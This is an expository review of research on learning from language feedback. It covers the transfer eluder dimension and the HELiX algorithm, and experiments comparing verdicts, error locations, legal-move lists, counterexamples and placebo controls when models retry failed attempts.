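A hypothesis verifier checks hypotheses rather than attempts. It takes an action, the feedback on that action and a candidate hypothesis, and returns a loss ℓ between 0 and 1. The loss is 0 if the hypothesis is consistent with the feedback, but this does not prove the hypothesis true, just as passing a unit test does not prove a program correct.

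Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose chance of landing heads is 0, 0.1 or 0.5. If the agent calls heads and the feedback is "match", the agent can rule out 0. If the feedback is "miss", it can't rule out any of the three, because each allows tails. A fuller message, that the guess was too optimistic and the coin seems to favour tails, would count against the fair coin.

The theory rests on three assumptions:

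- **The agent can work out rewards from a hypothesis.** Given any candidate description of the task, it knows what each action would earn. The true description must be among the candidates.
- **The agent can interpret feedback.** It has access to a hypothesis verifier.
- **The feedback is unbiased.** For every action, the hypothesis that generates the feedback has the lowest expected loss. Individual messages may mislead as long as they do not do so on average.

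### The transfer eluder dimension

Xu and colleagues measure a problem's difficulty by the longest sequence of actions an agent can try in which each action's reward is still uncertain given the feedback so far. They call the length of this sequence the transfer eluder dimension. If it is small, feedback on a few actions settles the rewards of all the others. The word "transfer" refers to the agent's use of the feedback it observes to draw conclusions about reward.

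Formally, take a tolerance ε and a set of earlier actions a₁, …, aₙ. A new action a is ε-transfer dependent on them if every pair of hypotheses η and η′ that satisfies

Σᵢ ( E[ℓ(aᵢ, O, η)] − ℓmin(aᵢ) ) ≤ ε²

also satisfies |r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| ≤ ε. Here O is feedback that η′ would generate for the action aᵢ, r_η(a) is the reward for a under η, and ℓmin(aᵢ) is the lowest expected loss that any hypothesis achieves on that feedback. The first inequality means that feedback on the earlier actions barely separates η from η′. The second means that the two hypotheses then also nearly agree about the reward for a. If some pair passes the first condition and fails the second, a is transfer independent of the earlier actions, and trying it could still reveal something. The dimension, dim_TE, is the length of the longest sequence in which every action is independent of its predecessors at some tolerance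 of at least ε.

The eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013 for learning from reward, has the same form as the transfer eluder dimension but uses squared differences in reward in the first inequality. Xu and colleagues call feedback reward-informative if it separates hypotheses at least as well as their rewards do, up to a constant factor C. They prove that with such feedback, the transfer eluder dimension, computed with the loss multiplied by C, is no larger than the eluder dimension for reward.

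The proof starts with the longest sequence of transfer-independent actions. For each action, two hypotheses disagree about its reward even though the earlier feedback could not separate them. Since feedback separates hypotheses at least as well as reward does, the earlier rewards could not have separated them either. Every action in the sequence is therefore also independent in the sense that defines the eluder dimension, so the sequence cannot be longer than that dimension.

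In this sense, feedback is no harder to learn from than reward. The condition matters in practice because a fluent critique may not meet it if it omits whether the attempt passed. In *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026) find a comparable dependence on feedback when each question has several acceptable answers. If the learner is not guaranteed a rule that fits the data perfectly, regret can be constant, grow more slowly than the number of rounds, or grow in proportion to it, depending on which of three kinds of feedback the learner receives.

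### Finding a hidden sequence of five steps

Xu and colleagues' main example is a problem with L steps, S options per step, and one correct solution. The reward is 1 if every step is correct and 0 otherwise. They compute how the dimension grows under four kinds of feedback. The last two columns below show direct elimination applied to a small case with five steps and ten options per step, like a combination lock with five dials.

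| Feedback after each try | Order of the dimension | Most tries needed | Average tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are correct | S^L | 100,000 | About 50,000 |
| Index of the first wrong step | S × L | 46 | 23.5 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | L | 6 | 5.5 |
| All the correct steps | Constant | 2 | 2 |

Suppose an agent must choose one of ten options at each of five steps, and only one combination is correct. If the feedback is only pass or fail, each failure eliminates one of the 10⁵ combinations, so the agent may need all 100,000 tries. If the feedback identifies the first wrong step, the agent can rule out the option it chose there and keep its choices for the earlier steps, which are correct. Each step has nine wrong options, so the agent fails at most 45 times and succeeds by the 46th try. If the feedback also gives the correct option for that step, each failure settles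 a whole step, and the agent succeeds by the sixth try. If the feedback is a full demonstration, the agent copies the answer on its second try.

These counts illustrate how the four rows differ, but they are not the dimension. When the feedback is the index of the first wrong step, Xu and colleagues' proof bounds the dimension at S × L + 1, which is 51 here. The dimension is 1 for feedback that gives a demonstration, although the agent needs two tries.

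The index helps so much despite being very short. It has six possible values, counting "all correct", so it carries at most 2.6 bits. On a first random try it carries about 0.52 bits on average, compared with 0.00018 bits for a pass-or-fail result. A long essay on the failed attempt could still leave the agent with 100,000 combinations to search if it omitted the position.

The index of the first mistake is also a single number, so a verifier could convey it as a scalar reward by awarding one point for each correct step before the mistake. The exponential gap in the table is therefore between an all-or-nothing score and one that locates the mistake, not between prose and numbers. A learner that only tried to raise the localised score would still use it less well than one that treated it as a location and kept the correct steps.

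Reporting every wrong step at once would help further. In another of Xu and colleagues' examples, the agent must find a hidden string of L zeros and ones, and the feedback marks each digit as right or wrong. With reward alone, the agent could need 2^L tries, over a million for 20 digits, but with the marks it can flip the wrong digits and succeed on its second try. In the five-step problem, marking every step would cut the worst case from 46 tries to 10, because the agent could test options for all five steps at once. A verifier that stops at the first failed check prevents this saving, although in many tasks the later steps have no meaning until the earlier ones are right.

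The example favors feedback by assuming that the agent starts out knowing nothing. Suppose instead that a model gets each of the five steps right with probability 0.8. It passes about a third of the time, so it needs about 3.1 attempts on average if it starts fresh each time. If it knew the first wrong step, kept everything before it and redrew the rest, it would need 2.25. With a probability of 0.5 per step, it would need 32 attempts starting fresh and 6 with the diagnosis. A diagnosis helps more when the task is harder for the particular model, so a weak model can gain a lot on a hard task where a strong model gains almost nothing.

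### The HELiX algorithm

Xu and colleagues also give an algorithm, HELiX, that achieves low regret when the transfer eluder dimension is small. In each round it works as follows:

1. It keeps the hypotheses whose average loss on all the feedback so far is close to the lowest.
2. It looks for an action that is best under every remaining hypothesis, and takes that action if there is one.
3. Otherwise, it finds the remaining hypothesis that promises the highest reward and takes the best action under it.

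The optimism in the third step is a standard way to explore. The agent earns a high reward if the promising hypothesis is right, and the feedback can provide evidence against the hypothesis if it is wrong. The search for consensus stops exploration once the remaining disagreements no longer affect what the agent should do. An ordinary language agent reads its history and commits to one plan, which is like picking one consistent hypothesis at random and acting on it. Xu and colleagues conjecture that this approach has no general guarantee because it does not deliberately explore.

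After T rounds, the regret of HELiX is at most of the order

T^(3/4) × (log N)^(1/4) × √dim_TE

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in T. N counts the hypotheses that differ noticeably to the hypothesis verifier. Dividing by T shows that the average regret per round falls as T^(−1/4), so halving this bound takes 16 times as many rounds. If the loss is a squared error of a suitable kind, the exponent 3/4 improves to 1/2, and halving takes only four times as many.

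An exponent of 1/2 is also the classical rate for learning directly from reward. The general bound for language feedback therefore scales worse with the number of rounds than the bound for reward, so any advantage has to come from the dimension. In the five-step example, the square root of the bound on the dimension falls from about 316 with pass-or-fail feedback to about 7 with the index of the first wrong step.

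The algorithm cannot run exactly as written on a language model, because nobody can list every text that might describe a task. The practical version prompts a model for three hypotheses and an action for each, then has the model score every action under every hypothesis. In one game of Battleship, under the hypothesis that a ship lay around squares A5 to B6, the model scored firing at E2 as 0.1, E5 as 0.3 and A5 as 1.0. HELiX takes the action that scores highest under all the hypotheses if there is one, and otherwise the action with the highest single score.

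Xu and colleagues tested this on Battleship and Minesweeper with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. In Battleship, the agent had 20 turns to find and sink three ships on each of 20 maps. After each shot, it learned whether it had hit and how long the ship was. In Minesweeper, it had 20 turns to uncover the safe squares. Hidden rewards measured progress, such as 0.5 points for hitting a ship without sinking it and 0.2 for revealing a safe square.

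HELiX earned more cumulative reward in both Battleship and Minesweeper than a baseline that proposed one thought and one action per turn. The best variant broke ties by subtracting the average score of some random actions, which penalises vague hypotheses that score every action highly. Xu and colleagues plot reward over the turns of a game but do not tabulate final scores. HELiX used 2.81 million tokens in Battleship, 4.02 times the baseline's 0.70 million, and 3.73 times as many as the baseline in Minesweeper. Without the search for consensus, the ratios rose to 4.51 and 4.59.

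Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra computation. The games also do not compare a diagnosis with a score, because every agent read the same feedback. They support the narrower claim that a model can act better when it considers several explanations of its feedback instead of settling on the first.

### Where the guarantees stop

The advantage of a diagnosis over a score depends mostly on the assumption that an agent can interpret its feedback. Xu and colleagues examined ten Battleship games by hand and found the true hypothesis among the model's candidates in about 96% of turns. Battleship is a favourable test, since a program generates the feedback and "hit" has only one meaning. Even so, in one transcript the model had hit the same ship at A3, A4 and A5, and one of its three proposals was that the ship might run vertically, which those hits had already ruled out.

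Small errors in interpreting feedback weaken the guarantee gradually. If the hypothesis verifier is off by at most Δ on average, the regret bound grows by an extra amount of order √Δ per round, so the agent may keep making suboptimal choices however long it learns. If the feedback is unrelated to the task, such as random text, the dimension is infinite, because even repeating an action leaves its reward unknown and the sequence of uncertain actions never ends.

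However, a large dimension doesn't prove that a problem is hard. If the feedback always names a best action but reveals nothing about the rewards of the others, the dimension can be unbounded, even though the agent only has to take the named action. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better measure could capture both cases.

*Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) deals more directly with misreading. Its agent tries to satisfy K hidden constraints, such as a film's decade and genre, from a list of H candidates. The paper distinguishes feedback that only contradicts a guess from feedback that names the missing constraint. If the agent guesses that the user wants a film from the 1980s, the reply "I wanted something from the 90s" contradicts the guess and names the right decade. "I wanted a comedy" names a new constraint but doesn't contradict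 the guess about the decade.

An agent that can only detect contradictions has to try candidates without guidance, so the number of tests grows with the number of candidates, H. If the agent can also extract a missing constraint from informative feedback with probability at least p, the number of tests grows with K/p instead, where K is the number of hidden constraints. With 200 candidates, four hidden constraints and p = 1/2, H is 200 and K/p is 8, before constants and logarithmic factors.

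A misread constraint can permanently exclude the right answers, so Li and colleagues' algorithm, TRACE, treats each named constraint as a proposal. It generates several outputs that satisfy both the proposed constraint and those it has already accepted, and accepts the new one only if no reply contradicts the set. On a film recommendation task, TRACE succeeded in 73% of cases when it could submit up to 20 outputs for feedback and 86% with up to 60. The best prompting methods reached 42% and 48% with the same feedback and limits, so the difference comes from how the agents used the feedback.

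When Li and colleagues corrupted the named constraints, TRACE was more robust than an agent that accepted every constraint immediately, as long as it could still detect contradictions reliably. Their theorem for named constraints does not cover this case, because it assumes that the agent may miss a constraint but never extracts a false one.

Both theories concern an agent that chooses actions while its way of interpreting feedback stays fixed, but training a model's weights raises further questions. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) analyses early training, when attempts are drawn from the original model. It finds that a reward-only signal can be rare and, even when some attempts succeed, can push the model's internal representation in very few directions. Training the model to predict the feedback as well adds a signal in directions that the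 reward barely affects. Critique-GRPO, which trains a model on answers it has revised after criticism, draws on Xu and colleagues' theory. However, the theory's bounds describe an ideal learner, and actual models often fail to use correct, specific feedback.

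## Retrying after a failure: which parts of the message help

When a verifier's report only enters the next prompt, any improvement on the retry comes either from the message or from the extra attempt. Experiments can therefore test the parts of a message one at a time. Five parts recur:

- **Verdict:** whether the attempt passed.
- **Location:** which step, line or field failed.
- **Observed value:** what the attempt had at that location.
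- **Admissible alternatives:** what the verifier would have accepted there.
- **Counterexample:** a concrete input on which the attempt gives the wrong result.

For the tour A-B-C-B-A in the four-city example, the verdict is a fail, the location is the fourth stop, the observed value is B, and the only admissible alternative is D. A counterexample is useful when the verifier is checking something that must work on many inputs, such as the solver that lists cities alphabetically. For that solver, a counterexample would be a map on which another order gives a shorter tour.

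Some systems also add a suggested repair. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) presents DRAGO, which corrects the specifications a language model writes when it translates problems into a solver's language. Each DRAGO finding includes an error category, the faulty fragment, the evidence and a repair instruction. A solver stops reporting errors once a specification runs, even if it describes the wrong problem. Criticism from a language model can catch such errors, but in the paper's tests it broke 11.8% of the specifications that were already correct, compared with 1.3% for DRAGO's rule-based findings. DRAGO also discards any rewrite that fails to reduce the detected errors, so the content of its messages explains only part of this difference.

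### Fifty text games and four kinds of message

In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal varied the parts of the message in TextWorld, a program that generates text adventure games. Two small models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, played the same 50 games under each feedback policy, with a limit of four model calls. Code outside the model checked each proposal, decided whether to accept it and controlled what the model read before its next call.

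Suppose the third command in an attempt is "open chest", and the game rejects it because the chest is locked. The table gives an invented message for each of the four policies, followed by the number of games each model actually won.

| Policy | Message after "open chest" | Qwen, of 50 | Llama, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | That command failed. | 14 | 8 |
| Location and observed value | step: 3; observed: open chest | 18 | 9 |
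| All details in named fields | step: 3; observed: open chest; allowed: take key, examine chest, go east | 36 | 29 |
| All details in prose | Step 3 was "open chest", which is not possible here. You can take the key, examine the chest or go east. | 35 | 29 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the list of alternatives. With only the location and the observed value added, Qwen won four more games and Llama won one more. Even if those four were the only games whose outcome changed, four changes in the same direction would occur by chance one time in eight. Qwen's gain of 22 games from the full message is much stronger evidence, with a p-value of about 0.003 even under the least favourable assumption about which games the two policies won.

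The location probably helped so little because the model already knew it. In a text game, an error usually appears right after the command that caused it, and the observed value only repeats what the model typed. In the previous section's five-step lock, by contrast, the index of the first wrong step was valuable because nothing else revealed it. Including the failed command in the message may even hurt very small models. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested four models with at most 0.6 billion parameters and found that showing them a failed action and its error made that action more likely relative to the correct one.

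The models did about equally well with prose and named fields, though with only 50 games, either format could still be better by a few wins. Named fields are still useful when a program has to route a failure to the right component, because it can read them without interpreting a sentence.

The format of the work being repaired may matter more than the format of the message. *Plan-and-Patch* (2026) compares plans with explicit boundaries between their parts to plans in numbered prose. Models succeeded more often with new plans in prose, but one type of model repaired failed plans more often when the plans had explicit boundaries. The repair comparison is only suggestive because the two formats had different sets of failures to repair.

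The policies ranked in the same order at the other call limits Ray and Goyal tried, so the result doesn't depend on the limit of four calls. The order also held in one setting with randomly sampled outputs. However, the method requires a verifier that can list the legal moves, and the evidence comes from two small models in one family of games.

### Is a list of legal moves a diagnosis?

Giving an agent a list of legal moves solves part of the task for it. *Keep CALM and Explore* (2020) notes that only a tiny fraction of commands is admissible in any given state of a text game. Human players normally have no list of legal moves, and *Towards Solving Text-based Games by Producing Adaptive Action Spaces* (2018) describes learning to form valid commands as a large part of playing.

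If a player could type 1,000 equally plausible commands and ten of them were legal, the list of legal commands would provide log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, of information and leave at most 3.3 bits for the choice among them. The list shows everything the game will accept, which narrows the search for a winning move but doesn't identify one. Even with the list, Qwen lost 14 games and Llama lost 21.

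Whether this is an unfair advantage depends on the application. A booking system has a list of free dates, and an agent that uses the system should have that list too. But in that case the system could provide it before the first attempt. None of the four policies does this, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models needed a diagnosis of their failure or just the list.

In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) separate a diagnosis from the answer more clearly. Their verifier checks translations of English sentences into formal logic. It uses a grammar to derive each sentence's possible readings and accepts a translation only if it is logically equivalent to one of them. They allowed three attempts to repair each of 500 rejected translations.

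| What the model saw | Repaired, of 500 |
|---|---|
| Rejection only | 24 |
| A short diagnosis | 114 |
| Diagnosis and structural differences from nearby valid formulas | 111 and 116 |
| All of that plus the valid formulas | 313 |
| All of that plus countermodels | 308 |

The third row has two results because Clark and Katz ran two prompts with the same feedback under different labels. The two results differ by five repairs, so the same difference between the last two rows is probably noise too. A countermodel, the logical version of a counterexample, is a situation in which the translation and the valid formula disagree. Adding countermodels didn't help here, but the model already had the valid formulas, and no condition tested countermodels without them.

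The short diagnosis raised repairs from 4.8% with rejection alone to 22.8%, without revealing a valid formula. However, the rejection-only condition was a weak baseline. The models always chose the most likely next token, so a nearly unchanged prompt tends to produce the same formula again. Random sampling might have produced more than 24 repairs in that condition. The diagnosis prompt also included earlier failed attempts, which the rejection-only prompt did not.

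The jump to 62.6% measures something closer to copying, because the model saw complete formulas that the verifier would accept, chosen for their similarity to its failed attempt. Clark and Katz acknowledge that this condition does not isolate the ability to correct an error without seeing such a formula. Acceptance also slightly overstates success, because the verifier sometimes accepts a reading that the grammar permits but speakers rarely intend, such as taking "some A is not P" to mean that no A is P.

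### Counterexamples instead of a count of failures

When an agent writes a rule or a program, there may be no short list of acceptable alternatives, but a verifier can still show an input that the rule or program handles wrongly. *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction* (Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy, 2026) tested this kind of feedback with regular expressions, patterns that accept some strings of characters and reject others. In each of 30 tasks, the model Gemini 3 Flash Preview had to write an expression from an English description.

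For each task, the verifier used a reference expression to generate 12 strings that the answer should accept and 12 that it should reject. An attempt succeeded if it classified all 24 correctly. After a failure, the A-CEGIS method returned up to two strings that the answer had wrongly rejected, which show that it is too narrow, and up to two that it had wrongly accepted, which show that it is too broad. Other conditions gave only a generic request to correct the answer, or only the number of failed checks.

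| Feedback, up to four turns | Solved, of 30 | Checks fixed per check broken |
|---|---|---|
| None, single attempt | 5 | – |
| Generic self-correction | 8 | 0.67 |
| Number of failed checks | 7 | 0.99 |
| Counterexamples | 27 | 2.52 |

The number of failed checks is a score, so this is a direct comparison between a scalar and a more detailed report. The model solved 90% of the tasks with counterexamples, 23% with the score and 27% with generic self-correction. With the score, its revisions broke about as many checks as they fixed, so the score showed how far the model was from success but not which changes would help.

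The two weaker conditions did not use their whole budget of attempts. Generic self-correction left 22 tasks unsolved, which would take 88 attempts at four turns each, but the reported average of 2.77 attempts per task implies only 83 in total, so some runs must have stopped early. By the same arithmetic, each of the two conditions left roughly 17 attempts unused, too few to close the gap of 19 or 20 tasks.

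A more serious problem is that the counterexamples came from the same 24 checks that determined success. On average, the first attempt failed about seven of these checks, and one message could reveal four of them. A model could therefore pass partly by fitting its answer to the strings it had seen.

Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy looked for expressions that passed the checks but were still wrong, using a longer run with up to seven turns. The model eventually passed all 24 checks in every task. They then compared each expression with the reference on up to 320 additional strings per round, and gave the model up to two more chances to repair it. Only 23 of the 30 expressions (77%) ended with no known error. The search added 80 counterexamples, at most eight per task, so at least ten of the expressions were wrong when they passed the original checks. They did not test the other feedback conditions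 this way, so the size of the gap in fully correct expressions is unknown. Any verifier that tests only some inputs can miss failures like these.

The counterexamples may also have clarified the task for the model. One description specifies a string that "contains 'dog', a character, or a numeral". The model's expression, `.*dog.*|\S`, accepted "hotdog", as a natural reading of "contains" would allow. After the additional counterexamples, it wrote `dog|[A-Za-z0-9_]`, which rejects "hotdog". The reference apparently used a narrower meaning than the English description did. The model could not have worked out that convention from a failure count, so some of the gap between counterexamples and scores may come from missing instructions rather than a failure to diagnose mistakes.

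In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) measured how much a counterexample helps a model that already knows which rule it has broken. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a set of 65 questions about what a dialysis machine must do in a given situation. A solver checked each answer against the machine's safety requirements, and the model could make up to five repairs.

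| Feedback after a rejection | Accepted answers, of 65 |
|---|---|
| None | 36 |
| Generic rejection | 38 |
| The violated requirements | 52 |
| The violated requirements and a counterexample | 64 |

Naming the requirement and adding the counterexample both helped considerably. The gap between the top two rows means little, because correct first attempts ranged from 30 to 35 across conditions with the same initial prompt.

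Here, too, the counterexample may contain the correction, because it is a state of the machine that meets every requirement but contradicts the model's answer. If the model wrongly answers that an alarm stays off, the counterexample has the alarm on. The solver also checks only whether the requirements imply the answer, so a less specific answer passes more easily. Comparing the 64 with an independent set of correct answers would show how many were complete.

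Counterexamples from execution also helped small code models. In *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), which uses placebo messages as controls, facts from executed tests helped more than any other addition to a prompt that already contained the failing code.

### When the agent corrects the wrong thing

Telling an agent where an error is helps most when the failure could have started in many places. *From Outcomes to Components* (Ye and Hu, 2026) describes such a case, using a model of road traffic in Sioux Falls. Ye and Hu changed the number of trips between some origins and destinations, which altered the traffic on many roads. An agent then had to use the road counts to choose which origin-destination pairs to correct and a factor by which to multiply their trips.

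In a small experiment in the paper's appendix, three models revised their first repairs of four faults. Scalar feedback included the error in the traffic counts before and after the repair, and whether it had fallen. Localized feedback added a list of the 20 roads with the largest remaining errors, along with summaries comparing trips with road counts.

All 12 revisions after scalar feedback kept the same origin-destination pairs. Five improved the result and seven left it unchanged. After localized feedback, three of ten revisions changed the pairs, and none of the ten covered fewer of the affected pairs than before.

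This pattern fits the idea that an agent given a score adjusts the size of its correction, while an agent given a location may correct something else. The evidence is very weak, though. If both kinds of feedback were equally likely to change the selection, all three changes would fall in the localized group about 8% of the time. The revisions also share the same few models and faults, and two localized revisions are missing. Ye and Hu don't report how much the localized revisions improved traffic, so the experiment can't show that they were better repairs.

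A larger analysis in the same paper covers 54 repairs that missed most of the affected pairs. On average, these repairs achieved 11% of the error reduction of a reference repair. Applying the best of 28 multipliers to the same wrong pairs raised this to 44%, while applying the model's own multiplier to the right pairs raised it to 79%. An agent that responds to a score only by tuning the multiplier therefore soon reaches a limit.

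A list of roads can also mislead, because it shows where errors appear but not what caused them. Traffic on one road combines trips between many places. In a separate test with a widespread fault, four of five models chose pairs of places whose identifiers matched the endpoints of the roads with large errors, although the fault also affected trips between other places.

Two further experiments support the value of locating the error correctly. In *Plan-and-Patch*, models tried to repair 175 failed plans with the feedback held fixed. When the system had to infer the faulty region from the run's history without help from a reference, success fell by 12 percentage points for a diffusion model, which can fill in text in any order, and by 8.6 for a model that writes from left to right. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026) tested repairs to mathematical optimisation models. Local repair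 guided by evidence rescued 11 of 40 cases, while generic repair without it rescued three. Both versions had the same error detection and number of attempts, but the evidence-guided version also restricted what the model could edit.

### Matching the message to the task

Different fields helped most in the three main experiments because the agents lacked different information. In TextWorld, the agent needed a command that the game would accept, and a program could list all the valid commands. Admissible alternatives suit tasks of this kind, such as filling in a form or calling a tool with a fixed set of options.

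The regular expressions had to classify strings the model had not seen, and there was no short list of correct expressions to offer. Counterexamples suit such tasks because each one shows a specific way the rule is wrong. They are more convincing as feedback when the final rule is tested on separate inputs.

In the traffic task, the agent had a reasonable idea of how to correct the data but often applied it to the wrong records. Including a location in the message could help, but ten revisions are too few to establish that it does. No experiment here compares all five parts of the message on one task, so the results cannot show whether alternatives help more than counterexamples, or whether either helps more than a location.

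## Tests of whether the content of the feedback matters

An agent that reads an error message and then succeeds might have succeeded without it. Other things change along with the message, and any of them could explain the gain:

- **Another attempt.** A model that solves a task 20% of the time will solve it at least once in four independent attempts 59% of the time, whatever it reads in between.
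- **A reliable stopping rule.** If the verifier accepts only correct answers, the agent stops as soon as it produces one, and nobody has to pick the right answer out of a pile of attempts.
- **The shape of the prompt.** After a failure, the prompt is longer. It may contain the failed attempt, some bullet points or an instruction to try something different, and these could change the next answer without telling the model anything about its error.

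Three controls test other explanations for a gain from detailed feedback. Blind resampling resends the original prompt until the verifier accepts an answer, up to the same number of attempts. If detailed feedback does better than blind resampling, extra attempts cannot be the reason. Binary feedback tells the agent only that its last answer was wrong, so a gain over binary feedback cannot come from the verdict or the stopping rule. Placebo feedback controls for the prompt's format by using the layout of a real report without any information about the error.

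An equal budget in these experiments usually means an equal number of attempts. This favours feedback slightly, because a prompt that contains failed attempts and error reports takes more compute to process than the original prompt.

### GPT-4 and the planning studies

Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati ran an early test in automated planning in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023). They asked GPT-4 to solve problems in Blocksworld, where a plan is a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. A program called VAL checked each plan, and GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds to get it right. The feedback had three levels of detail. The middle level gave the first move that could not be carried out and the condition it violated. If every move was possible but the plan missed some goals, the feedback listed them.

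| Feedback | Plans solved | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None, single attempt | 40 of 100 (40%) | 1.00 |
| Binary | 37 of 50 (74%) | 5.38 |
| First error | 43 of 50 (86%) | 4.18 |
| All errors | 43 of 50 (86%) | 4.42 |

Most of the improvement arrived with binary feedback, which contains no diagnosis. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that the amount of detail had minimal influence.

The sample is too small to support that conclusion. Detailed feedback left seven plans unsolved and binary feedback left 13, so detail nearly halved the failures. If the groups were independent, a 95% interval for the 12-point difference would run from about −4 to 28 points, which includes both no effect and a large one. An experiment with 50 plans per condition would detect a true 12-point difference only about a third of the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 170 plans per condition.

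The experiment also had no blind resampling, so it could not show whether GPT-4 needed any message. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*, added that control and used 100 problems in each of four domains. In the Game of 24, the model combines four numbers into an expression equal to 24. In graph colouring, it colours points so that no two connected points match. Mystery Blocksworld replaces the names of Blocksworld's actions and conditions with unrelated words.

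| Success rate (%) | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| Most common of 15 answers, no verifier | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |
| Blind resampling, 15 attempts | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Blind resampling, 25 attempts | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |
| Binary feedback | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| First error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| All errors | – | 34 | 83 | 6 |

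Comparing the second and third rows isolates the effect of the stopping rule. Making fifteen attempts barely improved success when the system chose the most common answer, but it raised success in every domain when a verifier checked the attempts. The verifier has to be reliable, though. When GPT-4 judged its own graph colourings, success fell to 2%. In a separate test, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings.

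Stechly and colleagues found very little difference between the levels of feedback, and attributed much of the gain to having enough guesses and a sound verifier. The results support this explanation in three of the four domains, where 25 attempts without feedback beat every kind of feedback. Those attempts can also use fewer tokens than 15 rounds of feedback because the prompt never grows.

Blocksworld is a clear exception. The model solved 87% of the problems when the feedback named the first error, 27 points more than with binary feedback and 19 more than with blind resampling for the same number of attempts. If the groups were independent, the 19-point gap would have a p-value of about 0.001. The gap between binary and first-error feedback was more than twice as large as in the 2023 paper, mainly because the success rate with binary feedback fell from 74% to 60% in the larger sample.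 The later study therefore strengthens the case for detailed feedback in Blocksworld, the only domain both studies tested.

The two versions of Blocksworld have identical logic, and VAL is equally exact in both. But GPT-4 gained nothing from VAL's reports in the disguised version, where a report might list "pain" as a required condition for the action "succumb". In the ordinary version, GPT-4 may have relied on the usual meanings of the words to turn a violated condition into a better move. Its first attempts at the disguised version also succeeded only 4% of the time, so it may have been too far from a correct plan for one correction to matter.

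### Detail that helped under one prompt and hurt under another

In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) tested newer models on the 8-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three grid until they are in order. The models had to write out all their moves without running code. Each attempted 50 puzzles with a plain prompt, one with examples of step-by-step reasoning, and one with examples of a simple search procedure.

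After a failure, the model had up to three more attempts, starting from the last legal position it had reached. Schepanowski and Ling compared three conditions:

- **Repeat:** the model receives the position as if it were a new puzzle.
- **Specific:** the model also learns what went wrong, such as which tile it tried to move illegally.
- **Suggestive:** the model also learns how many moves the shortest solution takes.

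The repeat condition is a useful version of blind resampling because it also controls for saved progress. A model that starts six moves closer to the solution has an easier puzzle, whether or not it receives an explanation.

GPT-5-Thinking had the best result with the search prompt, solving 30% of the puzzles at first and 68% after suggestive feedback. Its success also rose with more detailed feedback under the plain prompt, but fell steadily under the step-by-step prompt. GPT-5-mini showed the same decline. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had their best result, 18%, in the repeat condition, though Gemini also reached 18% with suggestive feedback and the search prompt. Llama 3.1 8B solved no puzzles in any condition.

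The rise from 30% to 68% overstates the value of the message, because it also reflects the extra attempts and the saved progress. The declines are also uncertain. Each puzzle is worth two percentage points, and the models sampled their answers randomly, so a few lucky runs could change the order of the conditions. Schepanowski and Ling do not explain why the step-by-step prompt would make detail harmful. The most detailed message differs from the middle one only by a scalar, the length of the shortest solution.

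In another condition, the models received a list of legal moves before every move. In the TextWorld games, a list like this produced nearly all of the improvement, but here no model solved any puzzles, and GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run. An 8-puzzle position has at most four legal moves, so the list rules out illegal moves but leaves the hard part, choosing a move that leads towards the solution. The comparison is confounded because the models in this condition also had to choose one move at a time and were reminded only of their previous move.

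### Placebo feedback for small code models

Mehmet İşcan's *Falsification, Not Exposure* separated the content of a message from its form, which none of these experiments did. It tested three code models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 290 combinations of a task and a model in which eight earlier attempts had all failed the public tests. Each condition allowed four new attempts. An attempt counted as a success only if it passed both the public tests and a second set that never appeared in the prompt.

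The real feedback listed up to six public tests that the code had failed. The placebo kept the same code, layout, retry instruction and number of bullet points, but replaced the facts about those tests with generic requirements.

| What the model saw besides the task | Solved, of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (blind resampling) | 26 |
| Failed code, retry instruction and test facts | 26 |
| Retry instruction only | 23 |
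| Test facts only | 15 |
| Failed code, retry instruction and placebo bullets | 11 |
| Failed code and retry instruction | 8 |

The model solved 15 more cases with test facts than with placebo bullets. It solved 22 cases only with the facts and seven only with the placebo (p = 0.004), so the content of the message mattered once the failed code was in the prompt. However, the full message only tied with blind resampling, because including the failed code lowered the number of solved cases from 26 to 8 and adding the facts brought it back to 26.

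The retry instruction does not explain the harm, because the model solved 23 cases when it received the instruction without the code. The remaining explanations are the code itself and the length it added. Adding the code and instruction increased the average prompt from 406 characters to about 1,290, and İşcan did not test a prompt padded to the same length with irrelevant text.

The two approaches tied, but they solved mostly different cases. Both solved the same six cases, and each solved 20 that the other missed. Much of this difference is luck, so it is weak evidence that combining the approaches would help. Blind resampling and the version with only a retry instruction also shared just eight solved cases, although their prompts were nearly identical.

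The timing of the successes is also weak evidence that facts reduce the number of attempts needed. After two attempts, 17 cases had been solved with the full message and eight with blind resampling. But every blind attempt uses the same prompt and has the same probability of success, so the slow start of blind resampling must be due to chance.

In the regular-expression experiment, the model saw examples from the same checks that determined success, so it could have simply fitted its answers to them. That concern does not apply to İşcan's trial, where 26 of the 35 cases that passed the public tests after the full message also passed the unseen tests, compared with 26 of 42 for blind resampling.

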